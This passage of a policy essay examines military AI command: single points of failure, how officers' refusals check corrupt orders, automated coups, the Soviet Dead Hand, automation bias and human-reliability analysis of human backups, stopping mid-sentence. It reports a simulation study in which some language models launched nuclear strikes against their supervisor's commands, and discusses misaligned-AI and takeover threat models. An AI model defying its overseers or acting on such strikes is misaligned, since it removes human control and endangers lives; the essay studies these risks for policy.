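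Chips are the slowest of these dependencies to cause trouble. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those that Nvidia and Google design. If its factories stopped, models already running would keep working, but armed forces couldn't easily replace damaged computers or add capacity during a long war. A design flaw in a widely used chip, however, could affect many suppliers' models on the same day.

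## What happens when machines replace people in the chain of command?

Losing its AI model weakens an armed force for a while, but if its machines keep working and obey the wrong person, the force can become a danger to its own country. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that replacing officers and soldiers with obedient machines makes this danger more likely because it removes people who might have refused a bad order.

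The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear command because its leaders were a single point of failure. Killing them might have prevented any retaliation, so they wanted a system that could outlast them.

### How refusals protect a chain of command

Orders become more specific as they pass down the chain of command. In Torges's example, an order to take and hold an island turns into many smaller orders to steer a ship to certain coordinates, prepare landing craft or fire at a particular target. This works only if people at each level accept the authority of the level above, but they still keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see on the ground, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful". Torges calls this a safety valve, because the rest of the force doesn't automatically follow when someone near the top goes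 wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corrupt order has to pass through five officers in turn and each has a 20% chance of stopping it. If they decide independently, the chance that it gets past all five is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

Each of the five officers in this example passes on 80% of corrupt orders, so one officer alone is a weak safeguard, but together they stop about two-thirds of such orders. If machines that never refuse replace four of the officers, 80% of corrupt orders get through.

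In practice, officers' refusals are correlated. Officers in one army have had much the same training, and whoever issues a corrupt order will probably tell them all the same story. A captain who receives an order from a colonel may also assume that the colonel has already checked it. Suppose each officer has a 2% chance of stopping a corrupt order that comes with a convincing cover story and a 38% chance of stopping a cruder one, and that half of all corrupt orders are of each kind. Each officer still stops 20% on average, but now about 50% of the orders get past all five. If the officers would always make the same choice, all five together would stop only 20%, the same as one officer alone.

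Superiors can also work around a refusal. In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The army replaced him and sent the troops in anyway. But refusals can spread. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, other units held back, and the coup collapsed within days. People tend to follow their colleagues, which lets bad orders through but can also stop them once a few people have refused.

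### From thousands of people to a handful

Torges sees machines replacing people from the bottom of the chain of command upward. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which do the work of human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused. The next step is a lead drone, or "mothership", that takes a broad objective, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divides it among a swarm. This moves the nearest person one level higher. In principle, machines could take over level after level until one person commanded a fully automated force.

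The danger grows long before that point. According to Torges, it depends on how few nodes (the people or machines that pass on orders) control a decisive share of the force, and that number tends to fall with each person removed. Replacing pilots or generals removes people who could refuse to join an illegal attack. There are many pilots, but each can keep only one aircraft out of the attack, while one of the few generals may keep out hundreds.

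Three kinds of threat could exploit this concentration. An outside attacker could hack a node that controls much of the force. An insider could use legitimate authority to stage a coup. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that governments and armies have always needed many people, which spreads power. It also argues that a head of state could press for military AI that puts the leader's commands ahead of the law. The third threat is a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

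There is some laboratory evidence that AI models can disobey orders. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a study that put twelve models, including Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, through simulations. Some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. Those models are now old and none controlled anything real, so the study can't show how often a current system would disobey on a military network.

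Defending against one of these threats can also make another worse. Training machines never to question an order would help with misalignment, where the danger is a machine that doesn't obey enough, but it would also help a hacker or a general plotting a coup.

### Three safeguards from nuclear weapons

Nuclear-armed states have long had to manage overwhelming force in very few hands. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

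**Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Launch crews hold sealed codes for this purpose, and a drone could similarly require a cryptographic signature. That would stop an attacker who had broken into the drone's radio link but didn't have the signing key, but not a commander who had the key and meant harm.

**Containment** limits how much damage one compromised node can do. The electronic lock on a nuclear weapon does this, because a thief or rogue unit that seizes the weapon can't set it off without the code. For military AI, Torges proposes limiting how much of the force any one node can reach and avoiding weaknesses that the whole force shares. But limiting reach can conflict with the need for backups. The shared network in Wyoming that let one launch centre stand in for another also let a faulty centre jam the rest.

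**Soundness of command** is a check on the order itself. It can require more than one party to agree to commit the force, or let people lower in the chain of command refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. The closest nuclear equivalent is the two-person rule. In a Minuteman control centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

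The two-person rule protects against a rogue officer much better than against a rogue president. The two officers' job is to confirm that an order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise, and the United States has no equivalent check on the president. Nuclear practice therefore offers strong models for the first two of Torges's safeguards and a much weaker one for the third.

Torges expects this pattern to repeat. Commanders have good reason to pay for signatures and limits on reach, which protect their control from hackers, thieves and disobedient machines. They have less reason to accept a soundness check, which lets someone else block them and usually can't be installed without their agreement. The Pentagon's objections to Anthropic's limits on Claude fit this prediction.

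Commanders also have better reasons than self-interest to resist machines that can refuse orders. An enemy who learned what made a machine refuse could try to trigger a refusal during a battle. If thousands of drones ran the same software, they might all refuse at once. Under a proposal from the Modern War Institute at West Point, an AI agent could act alone on low-stakes, reversible steps, such as moving or collecting more sensor data, but would need a person's approval for a strike that risked irreversible harm. This keeps a person in control of such strikes without giving machines a general right of refusal, though it doesn't give anyone a veto over the top commander.

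### Perimeter and the dead leadership

In the early 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike could kill them and destroy most of their missiles before anyone gave the order to fire back. President Reagan's proposed missile defences might then stop the rest. In 1985 the Soviet Union brought into service a semi-automatic system, which Borrie describes in a history of cold-war automation published by SIPRI (2019), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

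Writers call it either Perimeter or Dead Hand. Borrie uses "Perimeter" only for a set of rockets that could broadcast launch orders by radio if other links had failed, and "Dead Hand" for the wider system that could have used them. Accounts differ on how it worked. In the semi-automatic mode that Borrie describes, the steps were roughly these:

1. The leadership sent a preliminary command, which prepared the nuclear forces to accept a launch order.
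2. Sensors looked for the ground tremors, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they found signs of an explosion, the system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked.
4. If the links were dead, it transferred launch authority to a few duty officers in a protected bunker, bypassing many layers of command.
5. The officers could then launch the signal rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

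Leaders had to switch the system on, and officers had to fire the rockets. The machine controlled when authority passed from the leaders to the officers.

Dead Hand could have made a mistaken war less likely. Leaders who believe they can retaliate only before the enemy's missiles land have a strong reason to launch on an uncertain warning. With Dead Hand switched on, Soviet leaders could wait to see whether the warning was real.

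But the system could also misinterpret a loss of communication. A single event might have met all its conditions, even though they look like a double check. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident near Moscow, it would have set off the sensors and perhaps cut the communication links. The sensors could not have identified whose weapon it was. The officers in the bunker might have had no one left to ask, whereas American officers whose telephone lines went dead in 1961 could at least try a radio.

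It is also unclear how much of a check those officers provided. Petrov had room to doubt a warning in 1983, but a crew whose checklist shows that every condition is met has in effect been told to stop doubting. Borrie quotes a description of the officers from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". Bruce Blair made the same complaint about American missile crews, who also follow preset instructions. If drilled officers nearly always comply, even without AI in the chain, each officer's chance of stopping a bad order might be closer to 2% than 20%, and five of them would let about 90% of such orders through.

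Borrie compares nuclear command to a dumb-bell, with warning at one end, launch at the other, and human judgment as the bar between them. Borrie advises that "the weights should not touch", and scholars including Perrow and Sagan have also warned against letting warning and launch interact. Dead Hand left only a small crew in a bunker to exercise human judgment between the two.

The United States had its own signal rockets but never built them into a system like Dead Hand, for fear of an accident. It relied mainly on the officers in its airborne command posts instead. A state can therefore guard against the loss of its leadership, a single point of failure, without automation, provided enough successors survive. Some Americans doubt they would. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a dead hand of its own (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Putting Armageddon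 on Autopilot*). One argument for such systems is that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Dead Hand was defensive, and by keeping it secret from the United States, the Soviet Union gave up whatever deterrent value it had. A government could instead announce an automated system to coerce a rival. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying one out would invite devastating retaliation. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, by removing the government's ability to back down.

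In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would give the order, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning network detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the arrangement.

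Each participant in the two public surveys saw one version. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The 117 members of Parliament (MPs) saw both versions, in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
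|---|---|---|---|
| 800 adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | About 9 points lower | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The MPs were more inclined to back down when the threat was automated, even though they thought an automated launch no more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a computer they couldn't bargain with, or may have thought it easier to justify a retreat to voters. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

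*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also measured reactions to a vague warning that made no explicit nuclear threat. Moving from that warning to an explicit threat under Putin's control increased MPs' opposition to defying Russia by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. Automating the threat added another 0.18 points, about half as much.

In a real crisis the effect might be even smaller, because a government could not easily confirm that a rival's launch software was switched on and had no hidden override. The experiments give a leader some reason to consider automation, but the evidence is mixed and comes from people who had nothing at stake in their answers.

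Leaders also have a strong reason to refuse automatic launch, because it removes their own ability to hold back. The desire for personal control that makes them resist a soundness check should also make them wary of this kind of automation.

### People fail too

Any comparison with machines has to count the harm that independent people do, because officers who can stop a corrupt order can also stop a lawful one. If each of the five officers wrongly blocks 2% of lawful orders, about 10% never get through, compared with 2% when only one officer remains. A force that failed to carry out a tenth of its orders could easily lose a battle. People also get tired and freeze under fire, and Torges lists freedom from such failings among the advantages that will push armed forces towards automation.

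Coups are a harder case for his argument, because they already happen in militaries staffed by people. Officers below the top have often led them with troops who followed their orders. If an automated force accepted only properly signed commands, a rebellious colonel might have nobody to lead. Automation could therefore make coups from the middle ranks less likely but a coup from the top much easier. Which effect matters more probably depends on the country. A state with restless colonels and a law-abiding president would gain from automation, but a later president might use the automated force to seize power.

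Full automation is still hypothetical. A person directs the Air Force's new drones from a crewed aircraft, and no country is known to have replaced several levels of command with machines. A partly automated air force would also leave soldiers and police on the streets of the capital, where their refusal to follow orders could still matter.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that rogue AI will use military force to overthrow governments, and worries that dramatic scenarios will put off the officials who need persuading. This objection applies mainly to the threat from misaligned AI and doesn't address the risk of a human leader with a loyal automated force. Steckler also accepts that poorly controlled military AI is already dangerous on a large scale, and expects many of the remedies for present risks to help with the more extreme ones.

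Governments can measure movement towards the extreme case without first settling how likely it is. Before approving a new system, a defence ministry or legislature could count how many people would have to cooperate in an illegal order to use, say, a tenth of the air force, with and without the system. If the number fell from 200 to five, 195 fewer people could block such an order by refusing, and the ministry could decide whether requiring a second signature at the top was worth the delay.

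## Can a person act as an independent backup to an AI system?

People who remain in a chain of command can stop a machine's mistake only if they notice it and can do something about it. Pharmacists do this job for doctors. A pharmacist can see what other medicines a patient takes, has a few minutes to check, handles prescriptions every day, may refuse to dispense a dangerous dose, and can phone the doctor if the computers go down. A person backing up an AI system needs the same five things:

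1. Separate information, meaning some evidence that hasn't passed through the AI system.
2. Enough time to look at it.
3. Current skill, which comes from recent practice at the task.
4. Authority to disagree, and the willingness to use it.
5. A way to act that doesn't depend on the system that has failed.

A promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any of them.

### Two shootings in 2003

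The US Army's Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an Army psychologist. In 1992, after the Army had used automatic mode against Iraqi missiles in the Gulf War, Hawley unsuccessfully urged caution about it.

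In March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) shows how little information the battery's crew had. Their computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and when no reply came, the Patriot crew fired.

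The computer had already used the missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so when the crew took it as confirmation, they were partly checking the computer's conclusion against its own evidence. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second type of identification challenge. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought this would probably have helped them recognise the jet as friendly. The crew had also trained to fire early and trust the system, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

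Commanders then kept launchers on standby so that a person would take a second look before a missile was fired. According to Hawley, radar interference later made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A battalion-level officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile hit a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

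An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The two shootings made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the system a "substantial success" for shooting down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. The automation was good at the job the Army had bought it for, but the people around it were not able to catch its mistakes.

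### Separate information

If software picks the sources it cites, those sources don't give a person independent information for checking its answer, and they can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician first answered 16 written questions alone. After each question, they saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether the passages supported that answer, and could then change their own. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

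The numbers are small, and the physicians' own ratings defined the two groups. A physician who was already starting to accept the model's answer may have rated its citations more favorably. Still, a passage can discuss the right disease without establishing the diagnosis, and the physicians often didn't notice the difference. They were also told not to look anything up. An officer who opens only the images attached to a targeting recommendation is in much the same position.

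Omissions are harder to check than claims. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that decision-support software structures a choice before a person gets involved. An officer can carefully examine three proposed strikes without learning that the software discarded a fourth.

People can't check some AI outputs when they receive them because there is nothing yet to check them against. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) distinguishes identifying an enemy vehicle, which someone can in principle verify, from predicting what the enemy intends. Even later results may not show whether a prediction was sound, since the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a false pattern in the data can succeed. The only real backup for a prediction is therefore probably a second prediction by people who haven't seen the first, which takes nearly as much staff time as working without the software.

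People often have information that the machine lacks. A liaison officer may know that an allied squadron is due home at midnight, or that a building has become a school. The Tornado inquiry complained that others in the force had this kind of information but it didn't reach the battery.

### Enough time

In an intercontinental missile attack, any check of the warning, the president's conferences and the launch orders must all fit into the 15 to 30 minutes before impact. Some checks are quick enough. In 1979, a comparison with sensor data exposed NORAD's false alarm in under six minutes.

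Checking a written assessment takes longer. Chanda and colleagues expected their physicians to need 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or under two minutes each. For each question, the physicians had to answer, read up to five short passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, and decide again. At 90 seconds per claim, one person would need half an hour to check a briefing with 20 sourced claims, which is the whole flight time of a missile. Ten people could do it in three minutes if they had the sources to hand and already knew who was checking what, but they would still be reading only the passages the software had chosen.

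In conventional war, commanders can slow down, so the time for each check depends on how many targets they want and how many staff they have. The number of people who reviewed the roughly 1,000 AI-generated targets on the first day of the Iran war isn't public, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a rough guide from before that war. With Maven, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The table applies those staff numbers and the estimates by Palantir's technology chief to 1,000 targets.

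| Staff | Working time per target |
|---|---|
| One person with AI for four hours (Palantir's estimate) | 14 seconds |
| 20 people, each working 12 hours | 14 minutes |
| 50 people without AI for two weeks (Palantir's estimate) | 4 hours |
| 2,000 people, each working 12 hours | 24 hours |

The 14 minutes is an upper limit, because those 20 people would also have other work to do. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting process. With four stages, each review would get less than four minutes. That might be enough to compare two recent photographs of a tank in open country, but it is very little time for finding out who lives in an apartment block.

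Getto argues that someone who approves a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping, and says this has already happened in Gaza. The thousand is Getto's illustration rather than a figure from staffing records, but it would leave 43 seconds for each recommendation on a 12-hour shift. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to judge targets from a system called Lavender were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, giving the reviewers more time wouldn't have helped much, because they would still have applied the same loose standard.

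### Current skill

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It covered only colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate fell by about a fifth, to 22.4% of 648 patients.

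The study didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed. The centres were also much busier in the second period, when they did 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. The result is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that three months of working with AI reduces doctors' skill by a fifth.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) tested which skills fade in airline pilots by putting 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and taking away different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument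 had failed.

Those are the skills an officer needs to back up an AI system, so the pilot study, though small, probably applies better to command work than the colonoscopy study does. An officer has to keep a mental picture of the situation and notice when the display stops making sense. The Army found a similar weakness in its Patriot crews. Officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to follow all the aircraft around them had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Nobody had measured those skills before and after, and the narrow training may have done as much harm as the automation.

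Military skill is also harder to maintain. Doctors and pilots practise nearly every day, while a missile-warning officer may never see a real attack. Simulators help, but Hawley warns that it is difficult to train for extreme situations, which is when the person matters. The Army also moves Patriot operators to other jobs before they become fully proficient. A decade after the shootings, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found that training didn't prepare operators for complex engagements.

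Another problem is that officers who learn targeting on Maven from their first day never had a manual skill to lose, so before-and-after studies can't detect its absence. A headquarters could keep the same number of staff for years while the last people who had built a target list by hand retired.

### Authority, and the willingness to use it

Rules can give a person the authority to overrule a machine, but consulting that person takes time. After the F-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This put the decision with controllers outside the battery, who didn't depend on its display. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask for permission.

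Someone with the authority to overrule a machine is also unlikely to use it if they believe the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest military-themed experiment on this bias, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in some rounds, chosen at random.

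After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. People seem to become readier to follow AI as they gain a little familiarity with it, then warier as they gain more. But these figures include changes after good advice as well as bad, so they aren't error rates. In practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than tossing a coin, so many had good reason to want help.

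In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing.

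This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training made the difference. The civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were much better at the task in practice. The cadets also weren't yet officers, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials, which would mean they relied on AI far too little. But that figure may be misleading, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Yet they counted 516 trials, which is nearly every time cadets would have received AI advice in the easy rounds (236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and advice in four-ninths of them, gives about 524).

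Language models may be harder to resist than a one-line recommendation, because they can argue. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue persuasively for a particular answer. In the first experiment, with 123 students, one group's assistant was wrong on the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer each time. On the fifth, which they had felt unsure about, 61% still ended up agreeing with the assistant, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

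Feedback made a large difference across the four experiments. People followed a consistently wrong assistant 21% of the time if they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time if they didn't. Without feedback, they were no better at resisting a bad assistant than a good one. The experiments differ from military work, since few military advisers have orders to mislead and students answering puzzles for course credit have little at stake. But the finding still matters because military staff often work without feedback. An analyst may learn weeks later, or never, whether the software identified a building correctly.

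Highly reliable software makes automation bias worse. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a model makes one mistake in 10,000 recommendations and an officer reviews 50 a day. The officer will see a mistake about once every 200 working days, and has to be paying attention that day to catch it. A Patriot general described the same problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

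Airports insert fake images of weapons into the pictures that baggage screeners see, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A headquarters could similarly plant known errors among its AI recommendations, but it would need a foolproof way of removing them before anyone fired, because test data can end up in live systems, as it did on warning screens in 1979.

Simpler remedies have a mixed record. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists a randomised trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not work, and another study in which design features that force people to think reduced over-reliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites evidence that showing a model's uncertainty helps people spot unreliable advice, while studies of explanations have conflicting results. The easiest way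 to make people think is to have them record their own answer before they see the AI's. The aircraft and physician experiments all did this, so staff who see the AI's answer first may do worse than the participants.

### A way to act without the failed system

A person who spots an error still needs some means of stopping it or doing the job another way. In the second Patriot shooting, the safeguard worked through the automation. The standby rule gave people control of one switch, but in automatic mode that switch also triggered the launch. According to Hawley, automatic mode was close to all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence what the system did.

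Turning the automation off wasn't a full solution either. Semi-automatic mode gave operators more control and a manual fallback against aircraft, but people can't work through the steps of a ballistic missile interception fast enough by hand. A battery that switched modes would have been safer for friendly pilots but much less useful against Iraqi missiles.

A person can usually block an AI system's output more easily than replace it. An officer who distrusts an AI-generated target can leave it off the list without any equipment. Producing a different list requires a way to get the images and intercepts without the failed software, and people who remember how to use them.

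### Do people and machines do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, which is what most military reviewers do.

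In one of their examples, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they got 69%. In general, the combination did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the human, and worse when it was the AI. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to follow the AI's advice. This is a problem for human backup, because reviewers will more often be the weaker partner as AI improves.

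The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study fit this pattern. With the model's help, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which was no better than the model would have done alone. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Because everyone answered unaided first, some of the gain may have come from reconsidering their answers.

A backup should be judged by the harm it prevents and causes, however, not by average accuracy. Suppose a model gets 10 cases in 100 wrong. A reviewer catches six of those mistakes but also overrules the model in eight cases where it was right, so the pair makes 12 errors instead of 10. Most people would still want the reviewer if the six mistakes were strikes on civilians and the eight were delays to lawful strikes, but not if the eight were incoming missiles that nobody shot down. Hawley accepts that operators who distrust the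 automation and keep intervening could get people killed during a mass missile attack.

People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's correct answer. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If that account is right, requiring both the crew and the computer to judge a target hostile before firing would have saved the airliner. The same rule wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because in that case the crew and the computer were both relying on the same missing reply.

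## How do safety analyses weigh automation against human backup?

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants estimate failure rates for people as well as for pumps and computers. In human reliability analysis, an analyst breaks a job into steps, such as noticing an alarm, choosing a procedure and opening a valve, and estimates how often a trained operator would get each step wrong. The analyst then combines these estimates with the equipment's failure rates to calculate the chance that the operator and the equipment will fail at once. If that chance is too high, the plant can retrain its operators, give them better instruments or add another automatic system.

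An operator who normally makes one mistake in 100 tasks may make mistakes far more often just after a machine has given a wrong answer. An analysis that leaves this out makes human backup look much safer than it is.

### How much does the machine's failure affect the person?

One of the most widely used ways to allow for this is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out for the NRC in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. THERP starts with the probability p that a person makes an error when nothing has gone wrong beforehand, then raises it according to how closely the task depends on whatever has just failed. The table applies THERP's five levels of dependence to a machine and a person who each fail 1% of the time.

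| Level of dependence | Person's error rate after the machine fails | Value when p = 1% | How often both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1% |

If the person's failures depend completely on the machine's, adding the person does not reduce the chance of total failure. With moderate dependence, adding the person makes total failure nearly seven times less likely than with the machine alone, compared with 100 times less likely if the person were independent.

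The formulas work much like the beta-factor model. In each, the person is certain to fail along with the machine in a fixed share of cases (one in 20, one in seven or one in two) and fails at the usual rate in the rest. Training the person to make a tenth as many mistakes therefore helps very little. At moderate dependence, cutting p from 1% to 0.1% reduces the rate of double failures only from 0.151% to 0.144%. Moving from moderate to low dependence, perhaps by giving the person a gauge with its own sensor, cuts double failures by about 60%.

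The fractions look precise but have a weak basis. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that nobody documented a technical reason for them. The handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts still use them unchanged more than 40 years later. The fractions also describe one human action following another, such as an operator misreading a gauge and then choosing the wrong valve, so they apply to a person who follows a machine only by analogy.

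Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, compared with THERP's 5%, 14% and 50% for the three middle levels. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures. Because every pair had at least one double failure, the estimates may overstate how strong dependence usually is. The wider analysis found that dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions used different parts of the display. This preliminary result supports giving a human backup a separate screen.

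Experiments with AI advice offer another rough guide. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the model was wrong (35%), which is between THERP's moderate and high levels. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, which is between the low and moderate levels.

The right level of dependence also varies with how the machine fails. An operator could be a nearly independent backup when the screen goes blank and a poor one when it shows a plausible but false reading. A blank screen may even make the operator more alert than usual. THERP can't represent that, because none of its formulas gives an error rate below p, the rate for an independent operator.

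Researchers have since tried to fix some of these problems. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, criticise THERP for covering the range of possible dependence unevenly, with no level between 50% and 100%, for instance. Analysts using *IDHEAS-DEP*, a newer NRC method, consider how the first failure changes the situation the person has to act in. A failed computer might leave an operator with less time, more alarms and a false idea of what is wrong, and the analyst adjusts the error rate for each change. This takes more work than choosing one of THERP's five levels, but it makes the reasons for the error rate visible.

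Analysts also distrust very low estimates of the chance that several human actions all fail. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) discuss minimum values for this chance. Such a minimum may have begun as a prompt to look for overlooked dependence between the actions, but many analysts have treated it as an absolute limit.

THERP's figures also leave out cases where a person overrules a machine that is right. In the example above, a moderately dependent person reduces missed failures from 1% to 0.15%. If the same person wrongly overrides 1% of the machine's correct outputs, that adds 0.99 percentage points and brings the total error rate to 1.14%, slightly worse than the machine alone.

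### What reactor regulators ask of a human backup

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumes that software may fail in every redundant channel at once. Its guidance for reviewers, *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), says that all but the simplest digital systems are too complex to test fully. To rule out a hidden defect by testing alone, a plant would have to try every possible combination and sequence of inputs. The guidance covers controls that fail to act and controls that act when they shouldn't.

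A company that wants to install digital controls must assess whether a shared defect could disable the plant's defences, and analyse what would happen if it did. It must show that it can prevent or limit the harm, or that the added risk is very small. If it can't show either, it must provide another way to do the digital system's job, which can be another automatic system or a person. Separately, the control room normally needs displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions, and these must be unlikely to share the digital system's defect. A company may propose another arrangement if the plant would be equally safe.

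NRC reviewers accept a person as the backup if the plan passes four tests:
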